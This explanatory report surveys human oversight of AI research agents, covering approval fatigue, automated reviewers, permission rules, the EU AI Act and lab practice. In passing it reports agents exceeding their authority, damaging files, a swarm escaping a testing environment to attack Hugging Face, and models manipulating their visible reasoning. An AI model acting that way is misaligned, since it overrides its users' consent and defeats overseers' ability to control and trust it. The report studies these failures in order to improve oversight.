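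A second model could extract the dataset's numbers separately, and the researcher could then review only the disagreements. This could cut the review from six hours to one or two, but it will miss mistakes that both models make. The researcher should therefore also check a few studies on which the models agree, starting with the largest, since an error there would move the estimate most.

The researcher reviews the analysis before the agent writes a draft, because a fluent draft can make a weak result look settled. They need to see the main estimate, any departures from the protocol and the number of analyses the agent ran. They should also check the raw results for suspicious patterns like eight zeros.

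A person should approve each step that binds the researcher or reaches other people, such as accepting a data-use agreement or submitting the paper, just before the agent takes it, whatever the earlier reviews found. Hours are a poor measure of the loss from a mistake at these steps, because part of it falls on people who never agreed to the risk. These steps are also few, and most take only minutes to check. A single approval request could cover the forty emails to authors.

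## How well people catch errors when asked to approve

A checkpoint before the agent submits the paper protects the researcher only if the researcher would notice an error. The choice of checkpoints above assumes that a reviewer catches only 14 per cent of errors, a figure based on an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. In other experiments, people caught as many as 76 per cent. The experiments differed in what people saw, how many requests they had to answer and how often a request was bad.

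### What makes an approval a check

Approval works as a check only if the person understands the action, has the time and knowledge to judge it, and can refuse. Suppose the drug study's agent attaches the full twelve-page data-use agreement to its approval request but sends it ten minutes before a deadline. The researcher won't have time to read it carefully. If the project has no other source for the data, the researcher may also feel unable to refuse.

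The researcher's refusal also has to be able to stop the action, which it can't do if the agent has already clicked "Accept". In the off-switch game, a person who approves everything adds nothing to what the robot would have achieved alone.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue may already be common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

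People may approve almost every request even when they read each one carefully. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to include a request they should refuse, without telling them.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people catch a dangerous command when asked to approve it, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a separate AI model that decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead.

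The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the software would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. A person who answers requests the way these testers did would therefore add almost nothing to what the software catches.

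Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the software's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth request.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. A researcher whose only copy of the data was at risk might check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The results don't include a count of the harmless commands that the testers or the automated reviewer would have refused, and a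 reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. However, users had chosen their own settings, and a model graded the harm.

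### What the automated reviewer gets wrong

The automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. A quick check first looks at each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. A slower check then reasons about anything flagged. In tests of an earlier version, the two together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. They missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

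In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In the drug study, the reviewer might mistake an instruction to "use the repository" for consent to its data-use agreement.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that no model can fully judge what a user wants, because that often depends on facts the user never typed. Its April 2026 survey found no product that relied on a model to judge the user's intent. That finding is now out of date, since Anthropic's automated reviewer does this by default for many users. But the reviewer's typical mistake is the kind the paper's argument would predict.

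If the software blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Automated reviewers judge commands much better when they can see what the commands would do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested one model as an approver of coding agents' commands. When the model saw only the command, 44.1 per cent of dangerous runs ended in harm. Giving it the full conversation cut this to 17.6 per cent, but it then blocked 61.8 per cent of the matching harmless runs. When it saw the command and evidence of what it would actually do, gathered before it took effect, harm fell to 1.0 per cent and the model blocked no harmless runs. So the approver that saw only the command mainly lacked information, as people who approve commands often do.

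### Rules that people write in advance

A researcher who is tired of approval requests could set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this approach with two others. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

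One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote four rules, which covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve every action | Model refers some | Rules set in advance |
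|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules and the model was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

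"Ask" rules account for most of this result. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. They approved 133 cases of overreach themselves, while only 15 went through under "allow" rules. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach in that category without blocking anything the task required, but participants couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

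It is less clear why this group approved so much. Its members saw only the requests that their own "ask" rules produced, so those who saw a request may already have been more open to the action. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group let more overreach through even when we count everything its "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people felt they had dealt with the risk by writing the rules. Yan's experiment can't test this, but the group's members did report feeling as much in control as the other groups.

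Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the randomization. Among participants who joined before that change, the gap was 25.0 points, though only 16 had written rules. The actions had no real consequences, and approving one wasn't always a mistake, since some people would welcome $12 travel insurance they hadn't asked for. But when an "ask" rule led the assistant to request approval for an action that participants had earlier said it should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

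For the drug study, this means an "ask" rule for contacting authors only postpones the decision. The rule is useful if the researcher will judge each request carefully. If the researcher already knows that the agent should never accept a data-use agreement, a "never" rule is safer.

### Showing people what an action would do

Many approval requests don't tell people enough to make a decision. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, and a few reports had both problems. Review therefore failed more often because nobody checked the action than because somebody misjudged it. The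 reports can't be used to measure how often review prevented damage, because people seldom post about damage they prevented.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking people for approval later, when they can see more of what the agent has done. Their system keeps an agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user has seen a list of the changes and accepts or rejects them all together. It still asks immediately before sensitive steps, such as reading a password, because nobody can undo those. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes.

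The agent's ability to undo its own actions is limited, though. When *Shall We Approve?* tested the same system but relied on the agent to do the undoing, 35.3 per cent of dangerous runs still ended in harm. Holding changes back would suit the drug study's dataset edits, but it wouldn't help with an email the agent has already sent.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report". The auditor is an approved recipient, but the agent has built the file from the raw invoices. The equivalent in the drug study would be sending a collaborator a table that contains individual patients' records.

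Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The first display showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one sentence.

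Unsafe approvals fell at each step, from 55.0 per cent with the short description to 43.3, 32.5 and finally 24.2 per cent. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it better may also have helped, but the adjusted improvement between the last two displays was 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening.

With the last display, people may trust the summary sentence when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each summary to the events behind it, but they haven't yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong. They also cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a better display helped people find errors in agents' work faster but made them more confident when they were wrong.

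The experiments give very different catch rates.

| Experiment | What people saw | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A command | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action | A description in plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| | Exact details as well | 6 of 12 | 56.7% | 10.0% |
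| | Instructions and full log as well | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| | The same facts, linked and summarised | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

We can't attribute the whole range to better displays. Bad requests were common in the two smaller experiments, and finding them often probably kept people looking. The researcher in the drug study might see one bad request in a hundred, which is closer to the testers' situation.

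Good evidence also takes time to read. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe, and the rates from Hossain and colleagues' experiment still hold. With the short description, a reviewer taking the median 16.3 seconds per request would spend about 4.5 hours, approve five or six unsafe requests and refuse 82 safe ones. With the linked display, at 33.2 seconds per request, the reviewer would spend more than nine hours, approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse 140 safe ones. Few people would keep that up for long, but if software settled all but 30 of the requests, reviewing the rest with the linked display would take about 17 minutes.

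### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Fatigue passes after a rest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents also cause a more lasting kind of damage. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Tests before release can't cover everything an agent might do, and checking only its final output misses many errors, so people have to supervise it while it works.
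2. To supervise it well, they need to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and stay alert.
3. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, and an agent takes that work away.
4. So the longer people rely on an agent, the less able they are to oversee it.

They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Bainbridge, who observed in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that operators of automated systems get out of practice and then have to take over in the situations the machine can't handle.

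In the drug study, a researcher who has extracted data by hand for years knows that some articles count patients in one table and prescriptions in the next, but a student who has only approved an agent's datasets may not know to look for this. An automated reviewer could make the problem worse, because it saves people's attention by giving them even less to do.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't claim that it has happened. Companies often use people's approvals to evaluate and train their systems. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident summaries over ones that invite scrutiny.

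The argument is plausible, but its third step has mostly indirect support, including research on automation in other fields, developers' accounts of their own experience, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures whether people who supervise agents for a year become worse at catching agents' mistakes. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it is evidence of fatigue and only weak evidence of lost skill.

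People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for authorization partway through a plan, which is harder to follow. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Both problems make adaptation harder but don't rule it out.

Several of their remedies would take little enough effort to be worth trying anyway. The researcher could extract five of the 38 studies by hand before looking at the agent's numbers, which would keep the skill in use and provide an independent check. A colleague could also plant ten wrong numbers in a copy of the dataset and see how many the researcher finds. Finding seven would suggest a catch rate of around 70 per cent, though with only ten errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues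 warn that an employer could misuse such tests to monitor staff, so it would be sensible to let the researcher keep the results.

### Software for actions, people for plans

One response is to let software review routine actions while people review plans and results. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they saw, but only 3 per cent of requests to take a single action. People seem to engage more with a plan than with one command in a long series.

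However, the rate at which users reject plans doesn't measure how often they catch errors. Users may reject a plan because the agent misunderstood them or because they changed their minds, and still overlook a serious flaw in the plan they accept. To measure how well people review plans, researchers would have to plant flaws in the plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

Yan's results are also a little discouraging. In the second group, the model removed eight routine requests and left people with ten, seven of which were overreach. They still blocked no more overreach than people who saw all 18 requests. But the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up, and reducing fatigue is the main reason to filter requests.

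Reviewing results has problems too. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, most verdicts from expert reviewers favoured analyses that agents had picked from a hundred. Reviewers need to know how the agent got a result, and Hossain and colleagues found something similar for actions.

Even so, dividing the work this way seems right for most of the drug study. Software can check thousands of searches and file edits without fatigue. The user should rely on it less for binding actions, because its typical mistake is to treat an action as approved when the user hasn't approved it.

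Mitchell and colleagues might not object to much of this, since they recommend automated checks and reviewing related actions in batches. They also raise the problem of anchoring, which particularly affects plans. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so someone who receives a finished plan decides within the agent's framing. Suppose the plan compares people who take the drug with people who take nothing. The researcher might add a database, tighten the definition of the side effect and feel that they had reviewed the plan thoroughly. They might never consider comparing the drug with a rival treatment, which could well be the better study.

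The 39 per cent figure doesn't resolve this objection, because a person can reject a plan and still accept the question it was meant to answer. The objection matters most for scoping and the protocol, where many choices are defensible, and much less for data extraction, because the right number is in the article whatever the agent has suggested.

To catch errors in a plan, the researcher can write down the main choices before seeing it. For the drug study, these would be the patients, the comparison, the side effect and the result that would change their mind. This might take half an hour, and the researcher can then question any difference between their list and the plan. It also helps to ask the agent for two or three different plans, although it could miss the same problem in all of them.

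People may also skip checking afterward whether the agent followed its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law takes up some of these problems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out as amended in 2026, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

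- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

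Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), one reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready.

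Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a university built only for its own studies would probably qualify, but a commercial agent sold for all kinds of work probably wouldn't qualify just because a researcher used it. Article 14 is unlikely to cover the drug study either way, because searching articles and extracting numbers are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. That could change if the team turned its risk estimate into a medical product that advised doctors.

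Article 14 covers understanding and the power to refuse, but doesn't mention time. A hospital could give a doctor a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and still expect forty decisions an hour. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism, that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they knew someone was evaluating them, so a warning about automation bias may not achieve much on its own.

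## How laboratories and scientists set limits in practice

The companies that build AI agents also use them heavily in their own research, so every day they decide which tasks to hand over and when a person should step in. They let agents run for long stretches, but people still direct most of the work. Scientists in other fields often want to inspect more of the process, partly because their results are harder to test.

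### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system would be suited to extracting numbers from the drug study's 38 articles, but not to choosing the drug.

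This definition describes what the system can do. It limits the kind of task and requires a person to direct the system, but it sets no limits on spending, access to data or authority to act in someone's name. A team that gave such an intern a purchasing account would still have to set those limits itself.

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to do to communicating findings, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share. But the amount of output is only a rough measure of influence. A plan may take one paragraph while the program that carries it out takes thousands of lines, so an agent could influence a project's direction without producing much text.

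By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours a day for each person, or three agents running throughout office hours. The figure includes time agents spend on bad ideas, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output.

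Agents need more help as tasks get longer. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI published a second report in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), it estimates how often agents succeeded without anyone stepping in:

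| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

About two-thirds of the longer tasks in October either failed or needed human help. Success rates rose quickly, but OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. A task of four to eight hours takes at most one working day, while the definition of the intern includes tasks that take a few days.

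Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged its own success, which is a good reason to want outside measurements. However, a company that cared only about looking successful would probably have left out the interventions.

### When OpenAI tightened its limits

OpenAI also restricts where its agents can run, and in July 2026 those restrictions failed. The company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, it shut down a training service, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. Kahn reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. After that incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

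In August, OpenAI required staff to run its Astra model in more secure environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2 per cent.

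When OpenAI restricted one kind of model, much of the computing power went to other models. This may have been safer, since the concern was specific to Astra, but it would not be safer if the danger lay in the task or the data. In the drug study, forbidding one agent to open the patient records would achieve little if a colleague could give them to another agent. The restriction should apply to the records, whichever agent requests them.

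### From intern to researcher

OpenAI's next goal is what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "true automated AI researcher", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). The target date is March 2028. Kahn explains that such a system could run experiments with less human input or supervision and set its own research questions. Choosing its own questions is the main difference from the intern. OpenAI, however, describes the system as working under human supervision.

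For the drug study, the intern would receive a protocol and carry out parts of it. The automated researcher might choose the drug and the side effect itself. The person would then read about that choice along with the results, making them less of an operator and more of an observer.

That role depends on seeing what the system is doing. One of the main ways to check is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that advanced models can manipulate this text and can complete some complex tasks without producing any. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

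Agents may also lack the ability to do a researcher's job. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement.

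The test used only one technique, and its standard was a successful published idea, which most human attempts would also fail to produce. OpenAI's researchers gave a more mixed account in interviews for the November report. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about agents' research judgement. Agents can evidently contribute important ideas, but this is weaker evidence that they can choose and complete a whole project well.

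### What counts as human direction

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile on speed but easier to reconcile on control, because people can steer most changes even when AI writes most of the code.

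A third measure comes from Anthropic, which estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to a summary by The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

These figures can't be used to rank the three companies by how much freedom they give agents. Suppose the drug study's agent spends a day writing the analysis code, and the researcher corrects it once about how to group the doses. OpenAI's measure would presumably count the correction as an intervention, and Google DeepMind's would count it as a change that a person steered, while Anthropic's might still count the work as led by Claude. None of the three measures would show whether the correction was trivial or essential to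 the study.

People have also had to find new times to check the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff used early chatbots to write short pieces of code, then copied the output into a text editor. Copying gave them an obvious moment to read it. Agents now write and edit whole files, so people have to remember to read the code as a separate step. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80 per cent of their code but must check it line by line.

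### From approving steps to watching

Most users don't have Anthropic's engineers or procedures. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise agents in ordinary use, based on millions of interactions. Its data on experience come from Claude Code.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the software approve every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it, so it can contain many tool calls. The median turn took about 45 seconds.

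Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the drug study, a beginner might approve every database query. An experienced user might watch the list of articles grow and stop the agent when it starts collecting studies of the wrong drug.

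The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that more than 90 per cent of the time, even experienced users don't intervene. That figure applies to single turns, but many sessions contain several. If interruptions were independent, a 20-turn session would have an 85 per cent chance of at least one interruption at a rate of 9 per cent per turn, and a 64 per cent chance at 5 per cent. A low rate may also be appropriate when the agent is doing well.

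The bigger weakness is that people often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3 per cent of turns.

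Anthropic mentions other possible explanations for the increase. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The default settings at the time required manual approval, so beginners started that way whether or not they preferred it. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group. The study doesn't measure how many mistakes people failed to stop, so it can't show that watching works better than approving.

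Agents also stopped by themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35 per cent of the pauses that Anthropic classified, Claude Code offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it sought approval or confirmation before acting. These pauses are useful if the agent asks at the right moment, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

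Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step takes longer when a task has more steps, so people seem to do less of it on complex tasks, where an agent has the most chances to go wrong.

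Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval for every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment, in which professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, supports the claim about safety. The experiment doesn't support replacing all approvals with monitoring, since an agent can send an email before a person can read the log.

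As a compromise, a researcher could carefully review an agent's irreversible steps and leave the rest to software and spot checks. In the study, only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 tool calls would take eight irreversible steps. Some projects would have more, and Claude's classifications may miss commitments that look routine, but approving the irreversible steps would take far less effort than approving everything.

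Agents are also harder to monitor when a researcher runs several. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Nobody can follow four logs closely, so these researchers must rely on alerts, the agents' questions or inspecting the results.

Programmers can often check results quickly by running the code. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The company cautions that its findings may not apply to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

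### What 17 scientists would hand over

The AI research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, about what agents should do and what could go wrong. Many wanted help processing large datasets, writing code, documenting experimental procedures and handling repetitive administration. They hoped to spend the time they saved on fieldwork, mentoring or developing new ideas.

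They were more protective of judgement and learning. An early-career biologist deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible for it had learned nothing. For these two, the limit depends on who is doing the work as well as the task. An experienced reviewer might let an agent extract all 38 studies, while a doctoral student on the same project might do the first ten by hand.

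Ai2 identified five dimensions of trust in the interviews. The last column applies them to the drug study.

| Dimension | What scientists want | A matching limit in the drug study |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | To verify the methods and results | Every extracted number carries a page reference |
| Privacy | To protect sensitive information and control who sees it | The agent that searches the web can't open patient records |
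| Objectivity | To recognise bias, such as retrieving only studies that support a favoured idea | The agent lists the studies that contradict its estimate |
| Accountability | To know who verifies the findings and stands behind them | A named person signs off each stage |
| Transparency | To understand how the agent reached an answer | The log records exclusions, failed searches and every analysis |

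A correct answer would satisfy only part of this list. An agent might estimate the drug's risk accurately after opening confidential files it had no permission to read. The scientists would still object, but OpenAI's success rate would not necessarily reveal the violation. Ai2 therefore proposes testing whether research agents overlook contrary evidence or open files without permission, as well as whether they finish the job. It hasn't built these tests yet and wants scientists to help design them.

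Seventeen interviews are too few to show what most scientists think. Ai2 also found the interviewees through a network from its earlier surveys, so they may be more interested in AI than their colleagues. The interviews are better evidence of the kinds of limit that matter to researchers than of how many researchers want each one. Some interviewees were excited by the prospect of AI-driven progress, while others worried about what role would remain for human scientists.

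Many developers share their concern with checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders. Even mathematics, where programs can check many proofs, needs some of this validation. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others.

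### University guidance and Microsoft's draft code

Universities have begun to issue instructions that address these concerns. The Kempner Institute handbook says that agents are often most valuable today when they handle a single stage, such as a cited literature brief, under the researcher's direction. It reserves greater autonomy for well-defined, low-stakes tasks. If an agent carries out a whole project alone, the handbook advises researchers to treat the results as leads to verify rather than findings to report.

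The handbook also calls for a stopping criterion and a budget when an agent repeatedly designs, runs and revises experiments. The researcher should log the prompts, code, data versions and tool outputs, and link each reported number to the record behind it. Confidential data may go only to a service whose agreement with the university covers that level of confidentiality. For the drug study, this rule could determine whether the agent has access to patient records, however reliable it is.

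OpenAI and the Kempner Institute therefore agree that a person should direct the work, but the handbook is more cautious about what to hand over. That caution seems reasonable because OpenAI's researchers have their own engineers and a very large computing budget, and can often test their results within hours, whereas a small team studying patients may not discover a mistake for years.

Microsoft has proposed rules for the model itself. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft, published in September, that ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task. The company's models would have to accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around a rule.

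Under Microsoft's rule, if an agent in the drug study could get a missing number only by accepting a data-use agreement, it should leave the cell empty and explain why. The researcher could then ask the contracts office to sign the agreement or decide to do without the number.

The draft addresses a real weakness, since some agents in AuthorizationBench exceeded their authority while completing their tasks. But it only states a limit, and Microsoft wasn't yet using it in training. A revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027. We can't know how often models trained on it would obey until someone tests them.

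Companies' measures of success could also discourage agents from following such a rule. An agent that stops at the data-use agreement is counted as failing or needing help, while one that clicks "Accept" without asking may be counted as succeeding alone. If developers train or choose agents by that score, they will favour the second. The Rundown AI gives a better example from Anthropic, in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. A fair measure would give an agent full credit for stopping to ask.

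### Who directed the search for a CRISPR-like system?

Records of how humans directed AI agents matter for credit as well as safety. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

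CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had a larger role in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

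The resemblance alone can't settle the matter, because two groups that search the same public databases may find the same thing. The dispute involves at least three separate questions, and each needs different evidence:

- The Copenhagen team's dated conversations and laboratory notes could show what it knew, and when.
- Anthropic's instructions to the agents could show whether a person had pointed them towards this family of enzymes or had picked this result from a long list of candidates.
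- Records of the training data and of who had access to users' conversations could show whether the team's work had reached the model or Anthropic's biologists.

A complete log of the 21-hour search would be enough to answer only the second question, and perhaps not all of it. If a biologist had decided over lunch which enzymes looked promising, the log would start with the resulting instruction and omit the reason for it. If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, the log would also cover the equivalent of nearly 2,500 eight-hour days of work, far more than anyone could read. A short record of human decisions, written as they were made, would be much easier to use.

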